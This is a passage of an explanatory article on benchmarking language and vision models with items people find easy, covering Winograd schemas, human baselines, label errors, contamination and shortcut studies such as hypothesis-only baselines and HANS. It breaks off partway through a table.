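# Testing language and vision models with examples that people find easy: from Winograd schemas to Dynabench

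## What the tests are and what they compare

Researchers test language and vision models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions or images with known answers. Some benchmarks consist of examples that most people answer correctly without special training, and researchers check this by having people answer them. Researchers look for such examples that leading models get wrong, partly to learn what ordinary benchmark scores don't measure and partly to collect training data that might fix the models' weaknesses.

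In a recent example, someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and has to decide whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put the question 20 times to Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the leading models of late 2025, and got no correct answers.

Models had overtaken people on benchmarks years earlier. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) reports that by 2023 the best systems beat the human scores on six of the ten tasks in SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests. Yet a model can match people on a benchmark and fail questions that people find trivial. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to accidental regularities in the benchmarks that make them too easy. The gap also depends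 on how researchers choose the trivial questions.

Testing models with questions that people find easy goes back to the early 1970s, when the computer scientist Terry Winograd used pairs of pronoun questions that later inspired the Winograd schemas. In the 2010s, large datasets with public rankings became the standard tests, and the time models needed to reach human scores shrank from decades to a few years. GLUE's creators thought the benchmark, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, was beyond the methods of 2018, but within a year models had left little room for improvement on it. Researchers increasingly turned to items chosen for difficulty, and platforms such as Dynabench had people write questions to fool a model that answered them in real time.

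### How a benchmark works

The makers of a benchmark usually collect items from one source, have people supply the answers, and split the items at random into a training set and a test set. Developers train a model on the training set and score it on the test set. Accuracy is the share of test items that the model gets right. Much of the research on examples that people find easy uses three tasks.

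Object recognition means naming what a photograph shows. The standard dataset is ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), by Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, describes its contest version, which sorts more than 1.4 million photographs into 1,000 classes. Each photograph has one label, so a picture of a cluttered desk might be labeled "computer mouse". The contest allowed five guesses per image and counted an error only if all five were wrong (top-5 error).

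In extractive question answering, the model marks a span of words in a given passage. SQuAD, by Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), has 107,785 questions on Wikipedia articles. One passage states that precipitation "falls under gravity"; the question is what causes precipitation to fall, and the answer is "gravity". Two scores are in use. Exact match is the share of answers identical to a reference answer, leaving aside punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for shared words:

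$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $P$ is the share of words in the model's answer that appear in the reference, and $R$ is the share of words in the reference that appear in the model's answer. If the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model marks "monsoon trough", then $P = 1$, $R = 2/4$ (articles such as "the" are not counted) and $F_1$ is about 0.67, while exact match is 0.

Natural language inference (NLI) means deciding whether a text entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. SNLI, by Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), contains 570,152 sentence pairs based on photo captions. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, "There are animals outdoors" is entailed, "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, and a hypothesis about puppies chasing a stick is neutral because it could be true or false. MNLI, by Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017),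 extends the task to 433,000 pairs from ten genres, including fiction, telephone conversations and government documents.

The human baseline is the score that people get on the test, and it depends heavily on who takes the test and how the researchers score the answers. For ImageNet, one annotator practised on 500 images and then made 5.1% top-5 errors on 1,500 test images, against 6.8% for GoogLeNet, the winning network of 2014. A second annotator practised on only 100 images and made 12.0% errors on a smaller sample, where GoogLeNet made 5.8%. GoogLeNet therefore did slightly worse than the first annotator but made about half as many errors as the second. Nearly half of the second annotator's errors came from overlooking the right class in a list of 1,000, which has little to do with eyesight. On SQuAD, the human scores were 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1. Rajpurkar and colleagues got them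 by grading one crowdworker's answer against the others', and most mismatches came from inessential words, as in the monsoon example, rather than from misreading the passage.

Researchers also test models in two ways. A fine-tuned model is trained further on the benchmark's own training set. A general model such as ChatGPT receives the task in a prompt, with a few worked examples or none (zero-shot). Declerck and colleagues cite 58.0% for zero-shot ChatGPT on COPA, a SuperGLUE task with two answer options, where the best fine-tuned system scored 99.4%. The distinction matters when interpreting errors, because a fine-tuned model's error may reflect what it learned from that one dataset, while a prompted model's may reflect the wording of the prompt.

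### Why a high score can mislead

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show the weakness of the random split with a toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers removed the link between position and shape, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to classify the objects by position instead of shape.

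Position here is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in one dataset but is not what the task is meant to test. In photographs, grass can be a shortcut for recognizing cows, and a network that relies on it fails on a cow at the beach. A test set from the same source cannot reveal that a network relies on a shortcut, because every rule that fits the source scores equally well, whether it uses shape, position or the number of white pixels, which differs because moons are smaller. Shortcuts explain much of the puzzle, at least for fine-tuned models.

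To separate the rules, researchers need a distribution shift, a difference between the kind of data a model was trained on and the kind it is tested on. Shifts differ a great deal in how much they lower accuracy. Williams and colleagues trained separate versions of ESIM, a network then near the top of the SNLI ranking, on SNLI and MNLI. The SNLI-trained version scored 86.7% on the SNLI test set, and the MNLI-trained version scored 60.7%. Yet the MNLI-trained version did about as well on five genres absent from its training data (72.1%) as on the five it had seen (72.3%). A drop under a shift therefore doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut, and steady accuracy under one shift is only weak evidence that accuracy will hold under another.

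A challenge set is a test set built to probe a particular ability or weakness rather than to mirror ordinary data. An adversarial example is an input that someone chose or constructed because a model gets it wrong, although the correct answer is clear to people. A challenge set may contain adversarial examples, but an expert can also write a challenge set without testing it on any model.

As any benchmark ages, its test items can end up in models' training data. This is called contamination, and it can turn a test of ability into a test of memory. To guard against it, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind test of elementary tasks, published only 112 of its 544 prompts.

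Saturation is the point at which leading models score so high that the test no longer separates them. This differs from reaching human level, since models above the human score can still differ from one another. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turn the idea into an index:

$$S = \exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}\right)^{2}\right)$$

where $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the best and fifth-best scores and $SE$ is the standard error of their difference. They found nearly half of 60 language benchmarks saturated. That count leans on a choice in $SE$: the formula treats a test of $n$ items as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$. Take scores of 95% and 93% on 10,000 items. With the discount the index is about 0.70; without it, practically zero. Dropping the discount hardly changed the ranking of the benchmarks, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same saturation category.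 The ordering is more trustworthy than the total.

### Three explanations of a failure

When a model fails an example that people find easy, it may lack the ability being tested, it may have the ability but apply it unreliably, or the example or its label may be faulty, and a single wrong answer isn't enough to tell which.

Evidence that models lack an ability is strongest when several models fail on many items. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes 85 visual problems, such as counting tangled loops, on which three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best of the six models tested, solved nine problems and none in 11 of the 17 task types. Even this result is not conclusive, because the models might have done better if the pictures had been presented differently.

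Cognitive scientists have long distinguished competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, how well someone does on a given occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates the difference with one student who passes a test by cheating and another who knows the material but fails from anxiety. Failure on the car wash question looks like the second case. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 0% to 85% when Jo's prompt made it set out the situation and the task before answering. Supplying facts about the car and where it was parked raised the score only to 30%, so missing information was not the main problem. However, this is one question and one model, and a prompt that makes the model state the goal solves part of the problem for it.

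Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested the idea on 1,145 requests with a hidden impossibility, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. They conclude that the failure is one of "elicitation, not competence", because models often produced the relevant fact when follow-up questions removed the distracting task. But those questions covered cases in which the model had already mentioned the problem and carried on regardless, so they don't show whether the same explanation holds when a model never mentions it. Even the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, failed to mention the problem on 31.1% of requests.

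Faulty labels are common enough to affect scores. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and 33.3% of the images had more than one valid label. One photograph of a suspension bridge is labelled "pier", so a model that answers "suspension bridge" is marked wrong.

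Selecting for failure concentrates such errors. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, took the 1,892 validation images that all 66 of a set of classifiers got wrong. By the new annotations 61% of these had a wrong label, against 11.1% overall. The arithmetic is simple:

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

where $\theta$ is the share of wrong labels among the surviving images, $\pi$ the share in the whole set, $c$ the fraction of mislabelled images that survive, and $f$ the fraction of all images that survive. With $f$ at 3.8%, $c$ comes to about a fifth, while fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled images survive. Only 11% of the survivors were what a search for hard images is after: correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no classifier could name.

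Label errors can also hide real failures. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned items from fifteen benchmarks in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* and found that frontier models of the time still missed some elementary maths word problems.

### Where the items come from, and what to ask of them

| How researchers obtain items | Who or what chooses them | Is a model consulted? |
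|---|---|---|
| Experts write questions | The expert | Usually not |
| Researchers edit existing questions or passages | The editor, or a program following rules | Sometimes |
| A program computes small changes to an image | A search for changes that cause errors | Yes, usually many times per image |
| People take new photographs under set conditions | The photographer, within instructions | Usually not |
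| A model filters a pool of candidates | The model's errors | Yes, for every candidate |
| People write questions against a live model | The writer, with a reward for errors | Yes, at every attempt |

When a model is used to build a test, the target model is the one whose errors decide which items are kept or earn a reward. A test made only of the target model's mistakes cannot rank it fairly against other models. Even if it is right 90% of the time in general, it scores zero on that test, and a weaker model that makes different mistakes will score higher.

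Human scores need the same scrutiny. Of 101 vision-language benchmarks surveyed in *HumanVQA* (2026), 49 report a human baseline and only one states a time limit. In SuperGLUE, people answered 100 questions from the BoolQ task, 3% of what the systems faced, and the crowdworkers on another task earned $3.60 an hour. Unequal conditions can also favour people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions comparisons in which people get instructions and practice trials while models get neither practice nor examples. Kelly and colleagues matched conditions more closely, giving people only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad because the models had no tools either. On the questions they kept, 90.8% of individual answers were right, but they kept only questions that at least three of four people solved, so that figure probably overstates human accuracy a little.

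Whether a failure rate estimates anything beyond the test set depends on how the items were chosen. If $n$ items are drawn at random from a defined source, an accuracy of $p$ estimates performance on that source, with a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Items selected because models fail them are not a random sample from any such source. Wu and colleagues, who used a model's errors to revise and select their requests, accept that their benchmark exposes weaknesses but does not estimate how often they occur in everyday use. Kiela and colleagues defend the selection by arguing that for systems in critical roles, the worst case matters more than the average.

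## Expert-written pronoun questions: Winograd schemas

Terry Winograd's doctoral thesis of 1972 contains the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, or the demonstrators if "advocated" replaces "feared". The grammar is the same in both versions, so readers must rely on something else, presumably what they know about councils, protests and reasons for refusing a permit.

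In 2010 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed using such pairs to test whether a machine understands language. Programs did little better than guessing until 2018, but by the end of 2019 one scored 90%. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts this history and concludes that the test didn't measure what its developers had hoped. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who developed the test with Levesque, helped write the paper.

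### An alternative to the Turing test

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine passes if a judge can't tell it from a person in a typed conversation. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012) agree with Turing that machines should be judged by their behaviour, but they think free conversation is the wrong behaviour to test. The machine has to pretend to be a person, for instance when asked its height. It can also dodge questions with jokes and small talk. ELIZA, a simple program from 1966 that imitated a psychotherapist, fooled some people partly because a therapist can keep a conversation going just by encouraging the patient to talk. Two judges may also disagree about the same transcript.

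Levesque and colleagues wanted questions that any English-speaking adult finds easy and that anyone can grade. They considered textual entailment, an early form of NLI, but thought the notion of entailment too unclear for untrained people. Most people who read a report that the police have recovered Munch's "The Scream" would infer that the painting is worth more than $1,000, although the report doesn't strictly entail it. People can answer a question about what a pronoun refers to without having to understand entailment.

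A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that meets six conditions:

1. The sentences are identical except for one or two words.
2. Both contain two noun phrases and a pronoun that could stand for either.
3. Readers naturally pick a different noun phrase in each sentence.
4. The answer doesn't follow from what a word can sensibly apply to. This rules out "The women stopped taking the pills because they were [pregnant/carcinogenic]", since pills can't be pregnant and women can't be carcinogenic.
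5. The answer doesn't follow from how often words occur together. This rules out "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so [fast/slow]", since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. Levesque and colleagues suggest replacing the racecar with a delivery truck.
6. Both sentences sound natural, and people understand them easily, ideally without noticing that the pronoun is ambiguous.

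The best-known schema that meets these requirements is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too [big/small]." The program sees one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and must pick one of two answers.

The pairing protects the test against a whole class of shortcuts. Suppose a program always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun. In the trophy schema it answers "the suitcase" both times, which is right for "small" and wrong for "big". Any rule that ignores the changed word behaves in the same way, whether it uses word order, sentence length or the topic. It gives one answer to both sentences, and exactly one of them is correct. On a test of $n$ schemas, its expected accuracy is therefore

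$$E[\text{accuracy}] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0\right) = \frac{1}{2}$$

Levesque and colleagues suggest a test of 50 schemas. At that length, the standard deviation of the score is about 7 percentage points, so such a rule would rarely score above 64%. If the test includes both sentences of every pair, the rule scores exactly 50%.

Pairing the sentences does not exclude cues that involve the changed word. A program that links "fast" to racecars and "slow" to school buses gets both racecar sentences right without considering what happened on the road. Only the conditions on word meaning and word frequency exclude such cues, and these are hard to check, unlike the one-word difference. Whether word frequency gives the answer away, for example, depends on the corpus and the counting method.

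### Why the set stayed small

Davis wrote most of the published schemas in the summer of 2010. He worked an hour a day for a month and almost always produced three schemas an hour. Later additions brought the collection to 150 schemas. A version in a stricter format, called WSC285, has 285 sentences. Many papers report results only on the first 273, called WSC273, to allow comparison with older work.

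Levesque and colleagues had expected schemas to be easy to write, and thought a vocabulary of about 500 words would be enough for a test. But English restricts the use of pronouns in ways that have little to do with common sense. In the original trophy sentence, "it" can refer to the suitcase. If the sentence ends "because the trophy is an awkward shape and it is too small", "it" can hardly refer to the suitcase, although a small suitcase would still explain the problem. A usable schema has to satisfy such restrictions in both of its nearly identical versions.

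Many promising sentences have no twin in which a changed word clearly changes the answer. In "Frank was jealous when Bill said that he was the winner", the winner is clearly Bill. Replacing "jealous" with "pleased" is meant to make Frank the winner, but Frank might also be pleased that Bill won. Levesque and colleagues had to make Bill a "longtime rival" and replace the adjectives with "vindicated" and "crushed". Crowdworkers can write far more questions than an expert can, but according to Kocijan and colleagues, larger collections have usually violated at least one of the six conditions.

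The set of 273 sentences is large enough to show that a program is far from human level, but too small to rank programs that score within a few points of each other. Trichelair and colleagues objected in 2018 that if ten programs guess at random, there is more than a one-in-three chance that the best will score above 55%. Kocijan and colleagues reply that 100 questions are plenty to distinguish a program at 50% from people at about 95%.

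People score below the "close to 100%" that the designers expected. In *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*, by Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz (2016), 21 people answered 89 schemas and 108 other pronoun questions, and 91% of their answers agreed with the intended ones. Most other studies of schemas found between 92% and 96%. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the sentences, since the reading that seems natural to an expert doesn't always seem natural to other people.

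### From chance to 90%

The only competition took place in 2016. The speech-technology company Nuance offered $25,000 to a program that scored at least 90% in two rounds and came close to human performance. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* that four teams entered six systems and that none got past the first round, which had 60 pronoun questions, mostly from published texts and without twin sentences. In one, a donkey wishes that a wart on its leg would disappear, "and it did". The second round, with real Winograd schemas, never took place, so the competition did not directly test the systems on them.

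The best entries in the Winograd Schema Challenge initially scored 48.3%. After the organizers fixed a punctuation problem in the input files, the best score rose to 58.3%. Charlie Ortiz, one of the organizers, told IEEE Spectrum that random answers would have scored 44% (*Winograd Schema Challenge Results*). The corrected score is 14 points higher than that, a little over two standard errors on 60 questions, so the best system was probably better than guessing, but not by much.

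| When | System | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | Best competition entry, corrected input | 60 pronoun questions | 58.3% |
| 2018 | Rule-based system that searches for knowledge | WSC273 | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Language models trained for the task | WSC273 | 63.7% |
| 2018 | Systems based on BERT | WNLI | No better than always giving the most frequent answer |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | WSC273 | 70.7% |
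| May 2019 | BERT, fine-tuned on pronoun questions | WSC273 | 72.5% |
| June 2019 | RoBERTa | WNLI | 89.0% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, fine-tuned on WinoGrande | WSC273 | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, not fine-tuned | WSC273 | 88.3% |

Most early systems analysed the sentence, looked up relevant facts in a knowledge base or through a web search, and combined the two using rules or formal logic. The first two steps were the weak points. Arpit Sharma's 2019 reasoning program solved 84.2% of WSC285 when people prepared the sentences and background facts by hand. It solved fewer than half when software analysed the sentences.

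Language models, which learn to predict words from large amounts of text, made these steps unnecessary. In 2018 Trinh and Le put each candidate in the place of the pronoun and let a model judge which version continued more plausibly:

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c \in \{A,B\}} \sum_{t} \log p(w_t \mid \text{text before the pronoun},\, c,\, w_{<t})$$

Here $c$ is the candidate, the $w_t$ are the words after the pronoun, and $w_{<t}$ are the ones before $w_t$. For the trophy sentence, the model compares the probability of "is too big" after "because the trophy" with its probability after "because the suitcase". Nobody supplies facts about sizes and containers, so if the model uses any, it has learned them from text.

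BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, at first brought no improvement on Winograd schemas. The GLUE benchmark included the schemas as an NLI task called WNLI. The premise is a sentence such as Winograd's, the hypothesis is "The demonstrators feared violence", and the system decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. WNLI has only 634 training examples, and systems based on BERT learned nothing useful from them. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan and coworkers turned the items back into pronoun questions and fine-tuned BERT on other pronoun data, some of it generated automatically. BERT then scored 74.7% on WNLI and 72.5% on WSC273. The initial failure was therefore at least partly due to format and training, so that failure was poor evidence that BERT lacked the necessary knowledge.

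Sakaguchi and colleagues raised the score to 90.1% by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a version of BERT with better pretraining, on WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 crowd-written pronoun questions. Both the model and the training data had changed since May, so the two scores don't show how much each contributed. RoBERTa's earlier score of 89.0% on WNLI doesn't separate their effects either, because another 2019 system scored 89% on WNLI but only 75.1% on WSC273.

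### Does success require common sense?

Levesque first argues that to decide who feared violence, people need background knowledge that isn't in the sentence, and that using this knowledge is what we informally call thinking. This is plausible for the councilmen sentence, but people also use the structure of a text to interpret pronouns, as the failed trophy sentence shows.

Levesque and colleagues then argue that a machine has no easier way to find the answer. They call the schemas "Google-proof", meaning that no obvious statistical test on a large body of text reliably gives the answers. This was nearly true for simple counts. Trichelair and colleagues found 37 sentences in WSC273 (13.6%) where word associations reveal the answer. In one of them, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. The answer is easy to guess because people repair roofs more often than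 trees. A program that solved all 37 and guessed the rest would score about 57%, far below the 90% reached in 2019.

But a language model estimates the probability of each word from everything before it, not just from how often two words occur together, and the argument includes no reason why such a model should fail. The weakest step in the argument is the inference that, because no simple statistic works, only knowledge and reasoning do. Levesque and colleagues expected explicitly represented knowledge to be the most likely route, but wrote that if statistical methods over large corpora worked better, "so be it".

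The argument also assumes that a program that can answer the schemas would have common sense in general, because the schemas draw on knowledge of space, time, emotions and social life. Several researchers doubted this from the start. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for one type of sentence among thousands, without any progress on understanding. Ed Hovy told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it. Kocijan was a graduate student when he built what his survey calls the first system to do much better than chance. Dan Weld warned in 2015 that researchers find ways to game any narrow test.

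The strongest conclusion is that a machine that passes the test is thinking in the full sense. Levesque and colleagues preferred the weaker claim that it behaves in a way that we would call thinking in a person. In 2012, Craig Boutillier asked them whether passing would convince them that a system was intelligent. In 2013, Ortiz suggested that systems should also explain their answers, to guard against success without reasoning. Yet in the 2016 interview he said that a convincing win would demonstrate "a significant amount of commonsense knowledge".

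Kocijan and colleagues now agree with the sceptics that the challenge, though easy for people and easy to grade, was not an adequate test of commonsense reasoning. They cite Elazar and colleagues (2021), who attributed the high scores to lenient evaluation, leftover cues in the data and leakage from the training text. When Elazar and colleagues corrected for these, the models' accuracy dropped significantly. Models that chose the right answer also often failed to pick the right explanation for it. The schemas' coverage is limited too, with only one about what people know about other people's beliefs and hardly any about crafts or farming.

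However, the sceptics' predictions fit some of the successful systems better than others. Hofstadter expected clever engineers to build systems for this one task, which roughly describes a model fine-tuned on 40,000 pronoun questions. But OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text in general, and it scored 88.3% without any fine-tuning. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis by Elazar and colleagues doesn't cover such models. They also object that a fine-tuned model may "know" that small objects fit better in large containers only when it resolves pronouns. This objection is less convincing for a general model, which answers questions about containers in many other forms.

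Newer evidence suggests that general models have much of the relevant knowledge but apply it unevenly, so the remaining doubt about the models of 2026 is more about consistency than knowledge. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) found that open models released between 2022 and 2024 scored lower on WinoGrande questions after rewording. Wu and colleagues tested requests such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, which involves the same kind of everyday physics as a trophy that doesn't fit. Models could often state the relevant fact but didn't act on it. Kocijan and colleagues wrote in 2022 that there was little evidence that language models could do commonsense reasoning "consistently well".

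### Contamination and what a score means now

Levesque and colleagues assumed that the answers would not be on the web. Davis then published the schemas there, and many papers reprinted them. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) searched for test items in four large text collections used to train language models. It found 58.2% of WSC273 in RedPajama, 32.2% in The Pile, 30.4% in OSCAR and 29.3% in C4. It found no WinoGrande items in any of them.

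The search counted an item as present if all parts of the question appeared in the same document, in any order. It didn't check for the correct answer, and it missed items with small changes in wording. The percentages are therefore upper limits for exact copies, but they may understate how much closely related text a model was trained on.

A model that has seen a question doesn't necessarily answer it from memory. If a model trained on RedPajama had memorized the answer to every item found there and guessed the rest, it would score about 79%. For The Pile, the figure is 66%. Exact copies alone therefore can't explain scores near 90%. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that 132 schemas were in GPT-3's training data, though in a different format. Accuracy was only slightly lower on the items without overlap, but the paper marks the result with an asterisk. Other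 evidence points to a larger effect, as Emami and colleagues (2020), cited by Gevers and colleagues, found that accuracy dropped significantly when they minimized the overlap.

WNLI provides a partial check for memorization, because its test sentences came from an unpublished collection. RoBERTa scored 89.0% on them in 2019, which is hard to explain by memorized answers. The score doesn't show that the model reasoned, since a fine-tuned model can learn cues that carry over to new sentences of the same kind.

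A score of 90% or more on WSC273 today shows that a model can resolve pronouns in short English sentences, many of which it has probably seen before. Such scores don't help to rank models, because the standard error at 90% on 273 items is 1.8 points, the same as the difference between RoBERTa and GPT-3, and people disagree with several percent of the intended answers. A low score from a current model would be surprising, and after the experience with WNLI, the first thing to check would be the format of the questions.

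New schemas would solve the problem of memorized answers but not of narrow coverage. Davis wrote another 60 in 2015 and kept them unpublished. On 60 questions, the score of a model that is right 95% of the time would have a standard error of 2.8 points, which is small enough to detect a large drop from its score on the published set.

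## Studies that look for the shortcut a model uses

Researchers tried to keep shortcuts out of every Winograd schema by hand. Nobody can do that for SNLI or MNLI, for which crowdworkers wrote hundreds of thousands of sentences, so researchers look for the shortcuts afterwards. One method is to train a model without a part of the input that should be necessary. If the model still finds the answers, the dataset contains a shortcut. The other method is to test whether a particular model relies on a suspected shortcut, using items on which that shortcut gives the wrong answer.

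### Hiding part of the input

An NLI label depends on both the premise and the hypothesis, so a classifier given only the hypothesis should do no better than the majority baseline, the score for always giving the most frequent label.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. The classifier, fastText, used single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, against a majority baseline of 34.3%. On MNLI it scored 53.9% for genres in the training data and 52.3% for other genres, against baselines of about 35%.

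In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested a neural classifier on ten NLI datasets, giving it only the hypothesis. It beat the majority baseline on six of them, with 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MNLI. On the other four it always gave the most frequent label. On a dataset called SPR it scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result for a model given the whole input (80.6%). Many SPR hypotheses state, for example, that some experts or a campaign were "sentient", which anyone can judge without a premise. A high hypothesis-only score can therefore come from knowledge of the world as well as from quirks of the data.

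In SNLI, most of the cues seem to come from the crowdworkers' habits. The workers read a caption and wrote one sentence for each label, and they found quick ways to do it:

- For entailment, they replaced specific words with vague ones, such as "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "some".
- For neutral sentences, they added a plausible detail, often an adjective or a purpose.
- For contradictions, they used "no" or "nobody", or wrote that the people were asleep, which contradicts almost any activity.

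The instructions probably encouraged this, since their example sentences about two dogs in a field used the vague word "animals" and the purpose clause "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues call such traces annotation artifacts.

Poliak and colleagues measured how strongly a word $w$ points to a label $l$:

$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w, l)}{\text{count}(w)}$$

With three equally common labels, an uninformative word scores about 0.33 for each. "Sleeping" scored 0.88 for contradiction and "nobody" scored 1.00. But no single word explains much of the result. Gururangan and colleagues report that each of the five words most typical of contradiction appears in at most 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions. The classifier combines many such cues. Sentence length also helps, since half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral.

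Cues in the wording of hypotheses are hard to remove. If researchers delete every contradiction that contains "no", the word is left only in entailed and neutral sentences and becomes a cue for those labels instead. Later dataset papers, including "Adversarial NLI", report hypothesis-only checks on their own data.

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, applied the idea to questions about a passage. They hid the question by pairing passages with random questions, and hid the passage by replacing it with gibberish that still contained the possible answers.

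| Dataset | Task | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | Mark the answer in a Wikipedia passage | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| CNN | Fill in a name in a news summary | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| Who-did-What | Fill in a person's name, using a related article | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| Children's Book Test, verbs | Fill in a verb in the next sentence of a story | 52.5% | 55.7% | 36.0% |

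When the model had to fill in a missing verb in a sentence from a children's book, it did slightly better without the story, since the rest of the sentence often suggests the verb. On one of the 20 artificial tasks in the bAbI collection, a model scored 91% without the passage and 93% with it.

Kaushik and Lipton praise SQuAD as unusually well designed, but its low question-only score is partly due to its format, because a model can hardly pick out the right words when the passage is gibberish. A low score also rules out only cues that are visible in the part of the input the model was given. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed this with an artificial dataset in which a code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis together determine the label. Neither word predicts the label alone, so both partial classifiers fail, but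 a model given the whole input can score 100% without understanding either sentence.

They found a milder case in SNLI. A hypothesis-only version of BERT scored 70.1%, and adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%. For example, given "camera" as the extra word, the model correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, apparently because children in captions that mention a camera tend to smile.

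### Does a trained model use the cue?

A hypothesis-only classifier has to use cues in the hypothesis, because it receives nothing else. Early papers often treated this as evidence that models trained on whole sentence pairs use the same cues, though those models may not.

Gururangan and colleagues tested three models trained on whole pairs. They divided the test items into easy ones, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and hard ones, which it had mislabelled. DIIN, the best of the three models, scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models "rely heavily" on artifacts.

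The drop is consistent with that, but also with a weaker conclusion. FastText scores zero on the hard items by definition, and a model that used the same cues and ignored the premise would do little better. DIIN must have used the premise on many of them. The hard items may also be harder for other reasons, since the pairs a classifier gets wrong include ambiguous and mislabelled ones.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested the question more directly. They took SNLI pairs that a simple model had labelled correctly, presumably by using artifacts in most cases, and rewrote the premise but not the hypothesis so that the correct label changed. In one original premise, a girl walks an ox in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the new premise, she sits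 on the ox in the Sahara, so the hypothesis is entailed.

RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI data, labelled about 73% of 300 edited pairs correctly. It clearly used the premise, but the paper's title overstates the result. Accuracy was between 76% and 90% for five of the six kinds of label change, but only 42% for changes from neutral to entailment. With 50 pairs of each kind, the standard error is about 7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

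Writing such edits by hand is slow. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) instead replaced the premise with one from a randomly chosen pair, which makes the correct label neutral. They then counted how often a model changed its earlier answer of entailment or contradiction. Across ten datasets, reliance on partial input varied mainly by dataset, and models did not always use the cues found by a classifier that saw only part of the input. The test is lenient because a random premise is usually about something else, which a model can detect without working out what either sentence implies.

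RoBERTa's results were worse when the premises carried no information. In that setting, *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) found that the model's accuracy was 23.3 points higher on easy SNLI hypotheses than on hard ones, where it scored below chance. Together, the experiments suggest that RoBERTa uses the premise when it is informative and otherwise relies on the hypothesis.

### HANS: sentences on which the shortcut fails

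Researchers who suspect a shortcut can test for it directly. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that NLI models judge entailment by whether the hypothesis repeats words from the premise. This shortcut works well in MNLI. Among training pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, 2,158 support it and 261 contradict it.

They wrote 30 sentence templates and generated 1,000 pairs from each. The resulting dataset, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), covers three versions of the rule. The rule gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. For each version, the table shows one pair that the rule gets wrong, with the accuracy of a BERT model trained on MNLI.

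| Rule | Premise | Hypothesis that doesn't follow | BERT where the rule is right | BERT where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
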